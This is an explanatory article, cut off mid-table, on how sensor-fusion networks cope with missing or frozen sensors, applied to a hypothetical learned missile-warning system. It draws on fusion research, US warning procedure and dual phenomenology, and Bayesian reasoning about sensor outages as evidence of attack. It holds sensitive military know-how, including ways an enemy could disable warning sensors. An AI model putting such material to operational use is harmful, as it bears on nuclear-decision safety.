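A chat model writes free text, so when a picture is missing, it can describe one anyway or write that it needs one. The warning network outputs only a probability and cannot decline to answer unless its designers add that option. The network always receives some input in place of missing radar data, so tests that give a chat model a black image are a closer comparison than tests that give it no image.

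Chat models also learn from vast amounts of text, which helps them guess answers from the wording of a question. For the warning network, the infrared reading plays a similar role to the question. Ahmed and colleagues' formula for the extra loss does not depend on language, so here it becomes Info(Y; R | I), the information the radar adds once the infrared is known. If every simulated attack has an unmistakable plume, this quantity is close to zero, and training barely penalises a network that ignores the radar. If no training case includes a dead radar, training does not determine how the network responds to one.

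A warning network could therefore have the same causes of mirages, but the rates measured in chat models cannot predict how often it would fail. Those rates would be more relevant if a military used a chat-style model to summarise sensor reports for its officers. If the radar report failed to load, the model could invent a fluent account of what the radar had detected.

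## Can training or design make a model handle a missing sensor well?

A fusion model can learn to work without a sensor if its training includes cases in which that sensor is missing. Sui and colleagues trained a new copy of the sentence-and-picture model that had scored 66.4 without its picture, using examples both with and without pictures. The new copy scored 79.9 without the picture, close to the text-only model's 81.9, but scored 0.9 points lower than the original with both inputs. In two other designs, the same kind of training raised scores without the picture by 2.2 and 4.4 points and lowered scores with it by 1.4 and 0.5 points.

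### Modality dropout

The simplest way to give a model this practice is modality dropout, which hides whole inputs at random during training. Hwang, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2022), in *CramNet*, used it for a detector that combines a car's camera and radar. For the warning network, the training loop would be:

1. Take a training case with an infrared reading, a radar reading and the right answer.
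2. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is 0.2 or more, keep both readings.
3. If it is below 0.2, toss a coin to choose one sensor and replace that sensor's data with zeros. Never hide both.
4. Run the network and compare its output with the right answer, which stays the same whatever step 3 has hidden.
5. Adjust the weights to reduce the error, then take the next case.

The network therefore trains on both sensors 80% of the time and on each sensor alone 10% of the time.

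Hwang and colleagues found that the benefit depends on exactly what the training hides:

| What training hid | Average precision with both sensors working |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.2 |
| Scattered values from either sensor | 57.0 |
| One sensor's whole input | 55.8 |
| All of one sensor's detected points | 58.6 |
| The features of one sensor's points, but not their positions | 61.2 |

Hiding the whole input, which most resembles a dead sensor, gave the lowest score. The best version left the positions of the points in place, so the network still received the locations of the hidden sensor's detections. A dead radar would not supply those locations, so the gain of five points is weak evidence about outages. Dropout did help with degraded camera images. When the researchers added noise to them, the model trained with dropout scored 2 to 10 points higher than the one trained without it.

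Random dropout also spends training time hiding inputs that the model barely uses. *ModalImmune* (Fu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how much the model's error changes when each input is removed, and more often destroys the inputs that matter most. The paper reports better resilience to missing and corrupted inputs. It also notes that many existing remedies train for specific patterns of missing data. Dropout, too, prepares a network only for the failures it imitates. MambaFusion, for example, was trained with whole sensors hidden, and it did worse with a narrowed lidar view than with no lidar.

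### Availability flags and learned tokens

If training replaces hidden radar data with zeros and does nothing else, the network still cannot distinguish a dead radar from an empty sky. An availability flag is an extra input that tells it which sensors are working. In the earlier example, the log odds of attack after an infrared alarm were −4.65 + 6.79R, where R is 1 for a radar track and 0 for none. Now add a flag M, which is 1 if the radar is off and 0 if it is working:

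log odds = −4.65 + 6.79R + 2.30M

When the radar is off, the software sets R to 0 and M to 1. The log odds are then −2.35, which gives the correct probability of attack, 0.087. When the radar is working but has no track, M is 0 and the probability is 0.0095, which is also correct.

The network has to learn the value 2.30 from cases in which the radar is hidden. If M is 0 in every training case, training never adjusts its weight, and the output during an outage depends on whatever value the weight started with. Flags and dropout therefore need each other. (A single extra weight is enough here only because the two sensors err independently. Otherwise the right correction would depend on the infrared reading.)

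A learned "missing" token works similarly, but replaces the absent data with a list of learned numbers. Hou and colleagues' cancer model, for example, did much worse when zeros replaced the token.

A yes-or-no flag cannot describe a radar that covers half of its usual sector or sends data that are a minute old. Designers could also give the network the age of the latest reading and a map of the sky that the radar can currently watch. But as with the tracking filter, a flag that still marks a frozen radar as working will give the network wrong information.

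### A separate expert for each set of sensors

Another option is to train one model for each set of working sensors and switch between them. The warning system would need one model for both sensors, one for infrared alone and one for radar alone. With the radar off, it would perform as well as a single-sensor infrared model because it would be using one. As with the conformal thresholds, though, the number needed grows quickly as sensors are added, and switching correctly requires knowing which sensors have failed.

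*MoME*, the detector presented in *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion*, has a camera expert, a lidar expert and a joint expert. For each candidate object, a small network called a router examines the camera and lidar data near it and sends the candidate to one of the three experts.

The researchers first train the experts on complete data. They then fix the experts' weights and train the router, removing the lidar in a third of cases and the cameras in another third. The router learns to pick the expert that matches whichever sensors are working.

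The table compares MoME with CMT, an earlier detector that also trained with missing sensors but has a single decoder:

| Fault | CMT (mAP) | MoME (mAP) | Candidates sent to camera / lidar / joint expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3 | 71.2 | 6% / 0% / 94% |
| Lidar lost | 38.3 | 42.5 | 92% / 0% / 8% |
| Cameras lost | 61.7 | 63.6 | 0% / 100% / 0% |
| Lidar view narrowed to 120° | 43.9 | 50.6 | 62% / 0% / 38% |
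| Mud on the cameras | 65.0 | 65.6 | 4% / 15% / 81% |

The largest gain came when the lidar's field of view was narrowed, a failure that never appeared in training. The router could use the joint expert where the lidar still worked and the camera expert elsewhere. When the router's input was the whole scene instead of the area around each candidate, MoME kept an average of 74.1% of its mAP under sensor failure, compared with 80.5%. A similar router for missile warning could use radar data in one sector and exclude it in another.

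The router does not detect every kind of fault, though. In fog, it sent 99% of candidates to the joint expert, slightly more than in clear conditions.

When the researchers instead ran all three experts and kept the most confident answer, mAP with both sensors working fell from 70.3 to 33.4. They explain that the experts were trained separately, so their confidence scores were not comparable.

In missile warning, this rule would fail even with perfectly calibrated experts. Suppose the infrared sensor raises an alarm and the radar reports a track. With the numbers from the earlier example, the joint expert gives "attack" with 0.895 confidence, the infrared expert gives "no attack" with 0.913, and the radar expert gives "no attack" with 0.917. The rule would choose the radar expert, which uses only one of the two sensors. The system should instead choose the expert with the largest number of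 valid inputs.

### Combining independent outputs

In late combination, each sensor has its own model, and a final rule merges the models' outputs. If a sensor fails, the rule omits the output from that sensor's model. This suits dual phenomenology, because officers can see what each sensor indicates before the rule merges the outputs.

The choice of rule matters a great deal. In the same example, an infrared alarm alone gives a 0.087 probability of attack and a radar track alone gives 0.083. Their average is 0.085, but the correct probability given both is 0.895. Averaging discards the main benefit of a second sensor, which is that two independent signs of attack are much stronger than one. The correct rule multiplies the odds from the two models and divides by the prior odds, so that the prior counts only once:

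0.095 × 0.090 / 0.001 = 8.55, a probability of 0.895

As before, this requires the sensors to err independently. If they do not, a network that learns from both inputs together could do better. *Robult* (Nguyen, Kamboj and Do, 2025) combines the two approaches, using a joint branch when every input is present and merging the outputs of separate branches when one is missing.

*RobustA* (AlMarri, Liaqat and colleagues, 2025) tested late combination on a system that detects violence and other unusual events from video and sound. The researchers trained one detector to work from either input, then took a weighted average of its two scores. With clean data, the system scored 80.0 in average precision, against 78.4 for an existing model that merges the inputs early. Distorting the contrast of every test video lowered the system's score to 69.2 and the existing model's to 52.5.

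One part of the method compares each input with a statistical description of the clean training data and gives less weight to inputs that fit it poorly. For example, if video had a raw weight of 0.1 and sound had 0.5, video would contribute 17% of the final score and sound 83%. An input that is completely missing gets a weight of zero.

For missile warning, this check could fail in two ways. A frozen radar picture of a quiet sky fits the training data, so the system would still give it full weight. Readings of a new type of missile might fit poorly, and the system would then discount them even though they were correct.

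### Changing a model after training

Retraining a large model can be expensive, so some researchers modify finished ones. Sui and colleagues' method, published in October 2026, builds on their finding that training with images turns some layers away from the patterns that a text-only model uses. It turns one layer part of the way back:

1. Train a text-only reference model with the same design as the full model.
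2. Compare the two, layer by layer. Choose the layer that combines a large angle between the models with a strong tendency, when the image is missing, to push cases towards the wrong answer.
3. Split that layer's weights into a main part, which covers the few input patterns it responds to most strongly, and a remainder.
4. Rotate the input patterns of the main part towards those of the reference model, along the shortest path.
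5. Put the layer back together, leaving the remainder and the strength of its responses unchanged.

The sentence-and-picture model improved from 66.4 to 74.4 when the picture was missing and lost 0.1 points when it was present. The gains on the memes and the chest X-rays were smaller, at 3.3 and 1.4 points. On BLIP-2, a larger vision-language model, the edit had an effect of only 0.01 points. Sui and colleagues suggest that the harm in such models may be spread over many layers.

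Retraining on complete and incomplete examples recovered more than the edit in all three designs where both were tested, including 13.6 points instead of 8.1 for the sentence-and-picture model. The edit preserved more accuracy on complete inputs, but it took only 7% to 22% less time than retraining because it requires a reference model. The reference model also scores higher than the edited model when the picture is missing, so a system that detects the missing picture could switch to the reference model. The edit therefore makes most sense when there is room for only one model, or when even a small loss of accuracy on complete inputs is unacceptable.

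In *Repair Before You Fuse*, Thai, Ly and colleagues (2026) address sensors that send bad data rather than none. They leave a trained detector unchanged and add small modules that correct the camera and lidar features just before the detector uses them. The corrections start at zero, so the detector initially behaves as before. The modules then learn from artificially corrupted data. On one detector, the average score across 20 kinds of corruption rose from 73.7 to 77.0, and the score in snow rose from 34.6 to 54.7. Accuracy on clean data barely changed.

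When Thai and colleagues added the modules to MoME, the share of mAP it kept under sensor failure rose only from 80.1% to 81.4%. They do not assume that their method can recover completely missing evidence.

### Elaborate methods against a simple baseline

Much of the research on missing inputs proposes complicated new networks. In December 2025, Rheude and colleagues reported that these networks did not reliably beat a simple baseline that masks out missing inputs and combines the rest with a standard transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots.

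In a test on about 10,000 hospital cases with blood tests, X-rays and heart recordings, three methods designed for missing data performed similarly to this baseline as more inputs went missing. One of them, IMDer, reconstructs the missing input with a diffusion model. IMDer took 203 seconds for each pass through the training data, compared with 15 for the baseline.

This test covered only one dataset, on which no method did very well. The baseline's AUROC was 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing, so a better method had little room to stand out. The wider comparison of 19 methods on nine datasets is stronger evidence. No method in it had more than about a 30% probability of beating the baseline by over 1%. Rheude and colleagues acknowledge that they began tuning the other methods from settings that suited their baseline, which may have favoured it.

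They also criticise the conditions under which researchers test some methods. Under IMDer's published instructions, researchers start with a model already trained on the complete version of the same data, then hide some inputs. A hospital that never took the missing scans could not do this. The objection matters less for missile warning, where designers could simulate both sensors for every training case and the radar would fail only after training. But the published results may be too optimistic for systems with gaps in their training data.

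The sensible starting point for a warning network is therefore a simple model with masks or flags for missing sensors, trained with modality dropout. A more elaborate design would have to outperform it under the same conditions.

### Monitors for failed and frozen sensors

A fusion model that copes well with a degraded sensor can mask the fault without identifying it, as Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*. They call for separate systems to detect and diagnose faults. Such systems would also set the availability flags and choose between experts.

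Late data are harder to detect than missing data. *Robust sensor fusion against on-vehicle sensor staleness* (2025) explains that sensors with synchronised clocks can still deliver stale data because of processing and transmission delays. Waiting for the slow sensor delays the whole system, and dropping its data wastes information. Each reading therefore needs a timestamp showing when the sensor took it, and the model needs training on readings of different ages.

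A frozen sensor may send old data with a new timestamp. Raw radar data contain random noise, so two identical frames in a row would be a strong sign of a freeze. This check does not work if the radar sends only a list of tracks, because an empty sky produces the same empty list every time. Operators could instead check whether the radar reports objects it should be able to detect, such as satellites in known orbits.

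A monitor can also compare sensors with each other. In a system for cars, Possenti and colleagues assume the radar is working correctly and use it to find faults in the camera and lidar. In missile warning, a disagreement between infrared and radar could mean that one sensor is faulty or that the infrared alarm is false. A monitor that treated every disagreement as a radar fault would switch off the radar, which is there to catch false alarms.

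Other faults develop inside the sensor and may not be obvious from its data. *VALISENS* (2025), a project on cooperative automated driving, extensively tested the reliability of vehicle cameras to identify internal failures for its monitor to detect. A radar's temperature, transmitter power and built-in test results could help reveal similar faults.

### What no remedy can do

No training method can restore information that only the missing sensor had. Nguyen and colleagues divide the information that several inputs provide about an answer into three kinds. For the warning network, this gives

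Info(Y; I, R) = shared + unique to infrared + unique to radar + joint

Either sensor can provide the shared information, but joint information, such as whether a radar track began where the satellite detected the plume, requires both. When the radar fails, even the best possible model keeps only the shared information and what is unique to infrared. It loses the joint information and what is unique to radar. Training with dropout cannot restore what is lost, because the infrared satellite still cannot detect a missile after burnout.

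Training also cannot cover every combination of faults. Suppose a sensor can be working, off, or degraded in one of four ways (noisy, partial, late or frozen), each at four levels of severity. That gives 18 states for one sensor, 324 combinations for two sensors and almost 1.9 million for five. MoME's success with a narrowed lidar view shows that a model can sometimes handle a fault it has not trained on, but designers cannot count on this.

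A model also cannot distinguish a false input from an identical true one without other information, such as a reliable time stamp or a second sensor. If a frozen picture of a quiet sky is identical to a live one, a network that receives only the picture must give the same output for both.

Random dropout has a further side effect, which is that it teaches the network that an outage means nothing. In the training loop, the radar disappears with the same probability whether the right answer is "attack" or "no attack". The outage therefore multiplies the odds of attack by

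P(radar off | attack) / P(radar off | no attack) = 0.1 / 0.1 = 1

A well-trained network will learn this ratio and ignore that the radar is off. This is correct for random equipment faults, but not if an enemy is more likely to disable the radar before an attack. The confidence penalty does not solve this problem, because it only discourages higher confidence when an input is missing.

### A test protocol

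A test of the warning network should show how it behaves in each state its sensors could be in. It could run as follows:

1. **Train the comparison models.** Build an infrared-only model, a radar-only model and a simple fusion model with modality dropout. Give all of them the same data and the same effort in tuning. Rheude and colleagues found that none of the recent methods they surveyed had reported tuning under a consistent protocol, and only 21% had reported error bars.
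2. **Test every set of sensors.** Run the full test set with both sensors, with infrared alone, with radar alone and with neither. Keep a missing sensor off throughout. With neither sensor, the network should report that it has no basis for an answer.
3. **Test each kind of degradation.** Include noise, partial coverage, delay and frozen data at several levels of severity, as well as sensors that fail partway through an attack. Possenti and colleagues have published a toolkit for cars with 94 fault routines, including 26 for radar, at four levels of severity. Missile warning would need its own version.
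4. **Keep some faults out of training.** Otherwise the test measures only how well the network remembers faults it has practised.
5. **Give the network wrong flags.** Mark a dead radar as working and a working radar as dead, and record how far the output moves.
6. **Report every condition separately.** For each one, give the rates of missed attacks and false alarms, the calibration error and how often the network declines to answer. Repeat the training several times and report the spread.
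7. **Test the monitor too.** Measure how many faults it misses, how often it rejects a healthy sensor and how long it takes to respond.

Results should include actual scores as well as the share of performance the network keeps when a sensor fails. When the MoME researchers chose the most confident expert, the detector's average mAP under failure was 113% of its mAP with healthy sensors. The ratio was this high only because mAP with healthy sensors had collapsed.

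If a fusion network with one sensor missing does worse than a model trained only on the remaining sensor, the system should switch to the single-sensor model during an outage. Single-sensor models also help check whether fusion is worthwhile. In Rheude and colleagues' tests, the simple fusion baseline had only a 53% probability of beating the best single-input model by more than 1%.

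## How does missile warning deal with a lost sensor now?

In US missile warning, as far as public documents describe it, the people who run the sensors report what they detect and, separately, how much of the threat area their sensors can currently watch. The system therefore does not rely on a single network to notice that a radar has failed. An officer who hears that the radar has no track can also find out whether it could have tracked a missile.

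### Infrared first, radar later

In *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, Lewis puts the flight time of a Russian missile to the United States at about thirty minutes. Infrared satellites are the first sensors to detect the launch. In an NZ Herald article on North Korea, the nuclear security researcher Bruce Blair estimated that US satellites would detect a missile's plume within one minute.

Radars have to wait until the missile rises above their horizon. The first US radar network for detecting missiles gave about fifteen minutes' notice of an attack, according to the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington. Putting these figures together gives a rough timeline for a missile from Russia:

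| Time after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| About 1 minute | Infrared satellites detect the plume |
| About 15 minutes | Ground radars detect the missile |
| About 30 minutes | The warhead lands |

The times depend on where the missile starts. Blair expected two radar sites in Alaska to detect a North Korean missile within a few minutes. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a study of US nuclear command systems for the Federation of American Scientists, gives 15 to 30 minutes of warning for an intercontinental attack but only minutes for a missile fired from a submarine. (Peter L. Hays, who wrote that study, is a different person from Peter Hayes, who analysed Strategic Command's instruction on missile warning.)

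For the first quarter of an hour of a Russian attack, then, a radar would show no track whether or not it was working. Officers need to know the radar's condition by the time the missile should have come into view, because a missing track doesn't count as evidence of a false alarm until then.

Losing the infrared satellites would mainly delay the warning. Lewis calculates that confirming an attack and launching US missiles before they are destroyed leaves the president at most two or three of the thirty minutes to decide. If the first sign of an attack came from radar, about fourteen minutes later than usual, there would be no time left to decide. The National Security Archive describes the US ability to launch on warning as rudimentary when it depended on radar, and more robust after infrared satellites arrived in the early 1970s.

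### How firm is the two-sensor rule?

Dual phenomenology is supposed to prevent a fault in one kind of sensor from starting a nuclear war. Hays describes how two false warnings of Soviet attack led the Defense Department to issue guidance on using independent sources. A training tape caused the first, in 1979, and a failed computer chip caused the second, in 1980. Neither fault was in a sensor, which shows that computers between the sensor and the officer can also produce convincing false warnings.

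Accounts differ on how binding the practice is. The Jamestown Foundation describes it as a requirement that two different sources confirm an incoming missile before the United States retaliates. Hays quotes softer guidance, which describes two sources as a way to clarify the situation and make an assessment as credible as possible. Lewis adds that the president has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. Dual phenomenology therefore shapes what officers tell the president, but these accounts do not show that it would stop a president from acting on a report from one sensor. Hays suggests that a report from the infrared satellites alone might be enough to wake the president.

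If the radar failed, the decision process could continue without a second check. Hayes describes no public rule for what officers should conclude when only one kind of sensor is available.

The check matters because few of the many launches are attacks. Hayes cites a figure of six to twenty missiles in an uneventful shift at Buckley, the Colorado base that handles infrared warning, and hundreds may fly in a day during a war. According to 1980s figures he cites, conferences to evaluate possible threats had become four times as frequent as in the late 1970s, but only six events led to the more serious threat assessment conference. No comparable public figures exist for today, so outsiders cannot work out how often the radar settles a doubtful case.

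### Separate ratings for infrared and radar

The most detailed public source on US procedure is Strategic Command's Instruction 534-16, a 111-page document from September 2011. The Nautilus Institute, which Hayes directs, obtained a redacted copy in 2018 through a freedom-of-information request. Hayes warns that a newer version may have replaced it and that much of the equipment may have changed, but he thinks the basic design is still relevant.

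The organisation of missile warning has changed since 2011, when an Air Force wing operated the infrared satellites. According to a later U.S. Space Force document, one unit, Delta 4, is responsible for operating both space-based and ground-based warning sensors. The procedure described below dates from 2011, and parts of it may still be in use.

Under the instruction, the primary manager for each type of sensor rates how much of a defined threat area that type can cover:

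| Rating | Share of the threat area covered |
|---|---|
| Green | 75% or more |
| Yellow | 25% to 74.9% |
| Red | Less than 25% |

Infrared and radar each get their own rating. Together, these two ratings determine warning coverage, which the instruction defines as a reflection of the system's ability to detect launches from land and sea with both kinds of sensor. (Hays states that the term "dual phenomenology" does not occur in unclassified government documents, but the released instruction uses it in this definition.)

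If the radar network failed, its rating would fall to red while the infrared rating stayed green. An officer would then know that the absence of radar tracks meant little. The ratings do the same job as the availability flag in a fusion network, but they inform a person as well as, or instead of, a model.

Infrared and radar can both be rated green even when much of an area has coverage from only one of them. If each covers exactly 75% of the same area and their gaps are in different places, only half of the area has coverage from both. If one is green at 75% and the other is yellow at 25%, there might be no place that both cover. These are worst cases, and the full instruction may contain a rule for combining the ratings that deals with them. Satellites and radars also watch different parts of a missile's flight, so comparing their coverage on a single map is a simplification.

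A colour rating also doesn't show where the gap is. Hays describes a lasting gap to the south since the United States decommissioned south-facing radars in Texas and Georgia. A missile on a southern route might set off an infrared alarm without passing through a warning radar's view. Radar would then be a missing modality for that route even if every remaining radar worked perfectly and the overall rating was green.

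### Stricter ratings for shorter flights

The instruction also covers theatre warning, which protects forces and allies in a region such as the Middle East from shorter-range missiles. Strategic warning has to be unambiguous, but theatre commanders accept more false reports to get warnings faster, because the missiles arrive so soon.

Each theatre unit's overall rating is the lowest of its ratings for sensors, processors and communications. This rule makes sense for missing data, because a satellite with a broken data link contributes no more to a decision than one that has stopped working. An average of the three ratings could still be high when no data was arriving.

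The standard for satellite coverage is also higher. For a green rating, at least two infrared satellites must be able to watch every part of the region from different angles, which helps them locate a missile in three dimensions. This overlap also provides a backup if one satellite fails, but not a second type of sensor, since all the satellites detect infrared.

For some regions, the system also calculates the weakest signal it can currently detect, which is close to what the theory of negative information requires. A working infrared satellite that can currently detect only large missiles gives no evidence that a small one is absent.

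The theatre and strategic systems share much of their infrared equipment, so a fault in it could affect both. Their standards for acting on a doubtful report would still differ.

### What happens when data stop arriving

If a theatre unit's rating changes, or is likely to change, for more than two minutes, the unit must immediately report the outage, its cause and when it expects to be working again. The Missile Warning Center then tells the affected region the status of the whole theatre system, and the unit reports again when the outage ends.

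The expected time of return helps officers plan, because a radar due back in three minutes might still confirm an attack, unlike one due back tomorrow. Short gaps can go unreported under the two-minute threshold, though, and by Lewis's account the president has about that long to decide. Hayes quotes this rule only for theatre units, and the rule for strategic warning may differ.

Communications can fail even when the sensors work. The strategic system sends each message over two routes, a fast one for normal use and a slower one that is more likely to survive an attack. When the fast copy arrives, software removes the slower duplicate so that one detection doesn't look like two.

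If the data lines or central computers fail, the units that operate the sensors pass their reports to the warning centre by voice, in fixed formats. If both main sites that process infrared data are lost, the instruction provides a contingency mode with its own rules for releasing and classifying reports and deadlines for giving them by voice. The exact arrangements are redacted. Hayes infers that they may involve "walkers", whom he takes to be officers who move between consoles to collect and reconcile information.

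Voice procedures include a set phrase for missing input. During a theatre missile conference, the unit in charge calls each participant in turn. If one does not answer, the unit says "Nothing Heard" and moves on. This tells everyone on the call that the participant is absent, so nobody can mistake the silence for agreement.

The same procedures become looser in a crisis. In peacetime, a theatre operator must take two actions to release a missile report, such as pressing the release button twice. In a crisis or war, the site commander may reduce this to one. The change saves time but makes an accidental report more likely when it could do the most harm.

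Some version of these practices existed before 2011. The contents list of an earlier Strategic Command directive on theatre warning, which The Black Vault has published, includes capability ratings, operational status reports and voice reporting.

### A judgement separate from the sensor status

The 2011 procedure separates rating a sensor from judging an attack. Sensor managers determine coverage, while the commander of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air-defence command, assesses attacks on North America. Strategic Command takes over if the responsible command cannot make an assessment. A change in a sensor's rating does not by itself change the assessment of whether missiles are on the way.

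This separation protects against the simplest silent failure, in which a dead radar looks like an empty sky. It works less well when a sensor fails without its manager noticing. A radar that keeps sending old data could keep its green rating, and officers would then get a false "no track" report and wrongly believe the radar was working.

It also depends on people connecting the two pieces of information under great pressure. Hayes points out that the instruction repeatedly calls for "unambiguous" information, although real information is usually degraded, and he considers it misleading to design a system around the expectation of clear information. His criticism is fair but incomplete, because the same instruction includes plans for outages and cancelled reports and states that the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated".

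### US systems in use and US plans

Automation in missile warning is much older than learned fusion. Hays describes how computers filtered signals from early warning radars and infrared satellites in the 1970s recognised missile plumes automatically. According to the 2011 instruction, the main infrared ground station also fused data into event reports. None of these accounts describes the use of a network trained on examples to combine infrared and radar data into one judgement about nuclear attack.

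People apparently still do much of the judging in older warning systems. SpaceNews' *Fusion engine for missile warning lacks a government dataset* (2026) quotes Paul Wloszek of the defence company L3Harris, who describes operators looking at heat signatures and deciding whether each is a threat. Hayes assumes that various AI applications now supplement the warning system, but he gives no example. Hays reports that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to use AI at the critical decision points of nuclear command.

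Hays describes a more ambitious future network in which AI would combine data from many radars and satellites, shift tracking from one sensor to another, and maintain coverage during an attack or a communications failure. Coping with lost sensors is an aim of this network rather than a test result.

A separate programme, FORGE, is replacing the ground systems for the next generation of infrared satellites, partly to improve data fusion. That improvement does not necessarily require a learned model.

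Certification is a further obstacle. The present infrared satellites have gone through a formal certification process intended to ensure they work exactly as designed, even under attack. Planned networks will add data from many smaller satellites that lack this certification. Hays asks how officers should weigh such data, and how anyone could guarantee nuclear safety once machine learning helps fuse it. For a learned model, certifying each sensor would not be enough, because the model's behaviour also depends on which sensors are working.

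Official statements focus on keeping people in charge. The head of Strategic Command told the Senate in March 2025 that AI would speed up human decisions and that a human would remain "in the loop". Congress has stated that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. Neither statement specifies what that human would be shown. Someone in the loop who received only a fused probability, without the separate sensor ratings, might not know that the radar was off.

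### Golden Dome and the missing data

Golden Dome, a planned US missile-defence system, is the most prominent current fusion project in this field. It is meant to shoot missiles down, not to advise a president on retaliation, but it would use many of the same kinds of sensor as missile warning. At a panel in March, industry executives discussed its fusion engine, which has to turn flat images from several sensors into a three-dimensional track within seconds (Via Satellite, 2026).

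SpaceNews's article on the same panel is about agencies that do not share their raw sensor data, although its headline could suggest that developers lack a dataset for training a model. Devin Elder of the defence company Northrop Grumman blamed classification, legal boundaries between military and intelligence agencies, and concerns about data quality. Neither article describes the fusion engine as a learned model, so the dispute is weak evidence about learned fusion.

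The dispute matters for lost sensors. Elder explained that some agencies prefer to share finished products they can vouch for. A finished product may leave out the noise and timestamps that would reveal a frozen sensor. It may also draw on a satellite whose data the fusion engine already has, so the engine could count the same evidence twice. Wloszek said that even within infrared, organisations have interpreted the same technical standards differently.

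Clayton Swope of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who moderated the panel, expected that the short timelines of missile defence would eventually require taking humans out of the loop, though he said "We're not quite there." Removing humans would be a much larger step for nuclear retaliation than for launching an interceptor. But if both missions used the same fused track, a design choice made for interceptors could also affect what nuclear commanders see.

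Forecast International's *The AI Challenge* (2025) suggests that infrared warning and tracking are the most promising places for machine learning in Golden Dome. It notes that sensor-fusion research, some of it at the Air Force Research Laboratory, is already experimenting with machine learning. One of its conditions for using AI is that the system rate its confidence, perhaps as a simple percentage, and have backups. A percentage would help only if it stayed calibrated whichever sensor was missing, which would need separate testing.

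### Chinese research and what it can show

China has both infrared satellites and large warning radars, so it could practise dual phenomenology. In an April 2026 analysis, the Jamestown Foundation argues that China probably does not, or at least does not make it a priority. Its evidence includes technical papers by researchers linked to the Chinese military. In one, researchers associated with a missile test complex in Xinjiang try to make missile detection faster and more automatic by fusing data from several sensors. In others, researchers use AI-assisted models to combine measurements from several sensors into a single output.

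Officers may be unable to tell from a fused score whether infrared and radar agree or one of them produced nearly all of it. Under time pressure, they might accept the score without asking for a separate assessment from each sensor.

The analysis also mentions, as an advantage of fusion, that it can maintain performance if one sensor fails. The vehicle tests showed that this depends on the design and training.

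The analysis also cites mixed evidence about Chinese priorities. A 2018 review of 904 Chinese-language technical writings on AI found that the main worry was missed detections, while US military analysts were more concerned with false alarms. An official at a Chinese military research academy was also praised for removing security measures that slowed command procedures. However, an expert writing in the Chinese military's newspaper in 2021 used false alarms from the Cold War to argue against automated retaliation, and several Chinese teams have studied how to suppress false alarms from infrared satellites. President Xi has also affirmed that humans should control nuclear decisions.

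The summary of the analysis says that China "likely lacks" dual-phenomenology safeguards. The conclusion is more cautious, saying that secrecy makes a confident assessment difficult and that research on fusion does not prove that China has no two-sensor requirement. The cited fusion papers, published between 2017 and 2022, also show what researchers were trying to build, not what a command centre uses.

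The analysis lists signs that would count against its conclusion. These include evidence that fused results only advise officers and do not form the basis for nuclear use, separate algorithms for each kind of sensor so that officers could still compare an infrared assessment with a radar one, and political leaders discussing false alarms more. Few of these signs appear in Chinese publications at present, but publications are limited evidence about secret procedures. The United States, for example, released its own 2011 instruction seven years late and with parts blacked out.

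## Is the loss of a warning sensor itself evidence of an attack?

A red coverage rating shows officers that the radar is down, but not why. The reason matters because an enemy may disable the radar before attacking. An outage is stronger evidence of an attack when sensors rarely fail for other reasons.

### Three kinds of missing data

Statisticians classify missing data by what makes a gap more or less likely:

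- The gap may be unrelated to anything of interest. A part in the radar burns out, as it might have done on any other night. Statisticians call such data "missing completely at random".
- Something already observed may explain the gap. Suppose that infrared alarms overload a shared data line and sometimes cut off the radar feed. Outages would then be more common during attacks, because alarms are, but an officer who already knew about the alarm would learn nothing more from the outage. The standard name for this, "missing at random", is misleading.
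- The gap may depend on the unknown itself, even after allowing for everything observed. An enemy destroys the radar because its missiles are about to fly. This is informative missingness.

In the first two cases, the radar is equally likely to be off whether or not an attack is under way, once the infrared reading I is known:

P(radar off | attack, I) = P(radar off | no attack, I)

Missingness is informative when the loss of data is itself evidence about what the data would have shown. Wartime sensor losses fit this definition because an enemy's plan, which officers cannot observe, can cause both the outage and the attack. But radars also break down on their own during wars, and an officer may not know at first whether the enemy caused an outage.

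### How much should an outage count?

In the earlier example, an infrared alarm with the radar off gave odds of attack of 0.095, or a probability of 0.087. To take the outage into account, multiply the odds by one more ratio:

odds = 0.095 × P(radar off | attack) / P(radar off | no attack)

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the radar would be off in half of all nuclear attacks and 1% of the time otherwise. The likelihood ratio is then 50, and the outage raises the odds of an attack to 4.75, a probability of 0.83, so what was probably a false alarm is now probably an attack.

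Now suppose that a conventional war is under way and the enemy is bombing radars to help its aircraft. The radar might then be off 30% of the time even without a nuclear attack. The ratio falls to 1.67 and the probability of attack to 0.14. The table shows how much depends on this one figure:

| How often the radar is off without a nuclear attack | Ratio | Probability of attack after an infrared alarm |
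|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (very reliable radar) | 500 | 0.98 |
| 1% (ordinary peacetime) | 50 | 0.83 |
| 5% (old or badly maintained radar) | 10 | 0.49 |
| 30% (conventional war) | 1.67 | 0.14 |
| 50% (as often as in an attack) | 1 | 0.087 |

The more reliable the radar, the more alarming its failure.

War makes the outage weaker evidence of a nuclear attack, but it can still raise the overall probability of one, because it would probably also raise the odds before any sensor reported. The figure of 0.14 is based on odds of 1 to 1,000. If they were 1 to 100, an infrared alarm would raise the probability to 0.49, and the outage would raise it further to 0.61.

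If a radar outage is evidence of an attack, a working radar is evidence against one. With the peacetime figures, a working radar roughly halves the odds of an attack (0.5 / 0.99 = 0.505). This would lower the probability of an attack after an infrared alarm and a radar track from 0.895 to 0.81.

A working infrared satellite can also offset the evidence of attack from a radar outage. If the satellite detects no launch, the odds of an attack are multiplied by 0.05 / 0.99, or about 0.05. Starting from odds of 1 to 1,000, a radar outage with no infrared alarm gives a probability of attack of only 0.0025. However, this applies only to missiles already launched. If the enemy disables the radar an hour before launching, the satellite will have nothing to detect yet.

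A network cannot learn these ratios from experience. If sensors are dropped at random in training, it learns a ratio of 1, and from maintenance records it could at best learn how often radars fail in peacetime. Someone would have to estimate how often radars fail in a nuclear attack, and revise the peacetime failure rate when a war began.

### What can disable a warning sensor

Most of the ways to disable a sensor deliberately have an innocent counterpart:

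| Hostile cause | Effect on the data | Innocent cause with a similar effect |
|---|---|---|
| Missile or drone strike | The feed stops | A failed relay or a cut cable |
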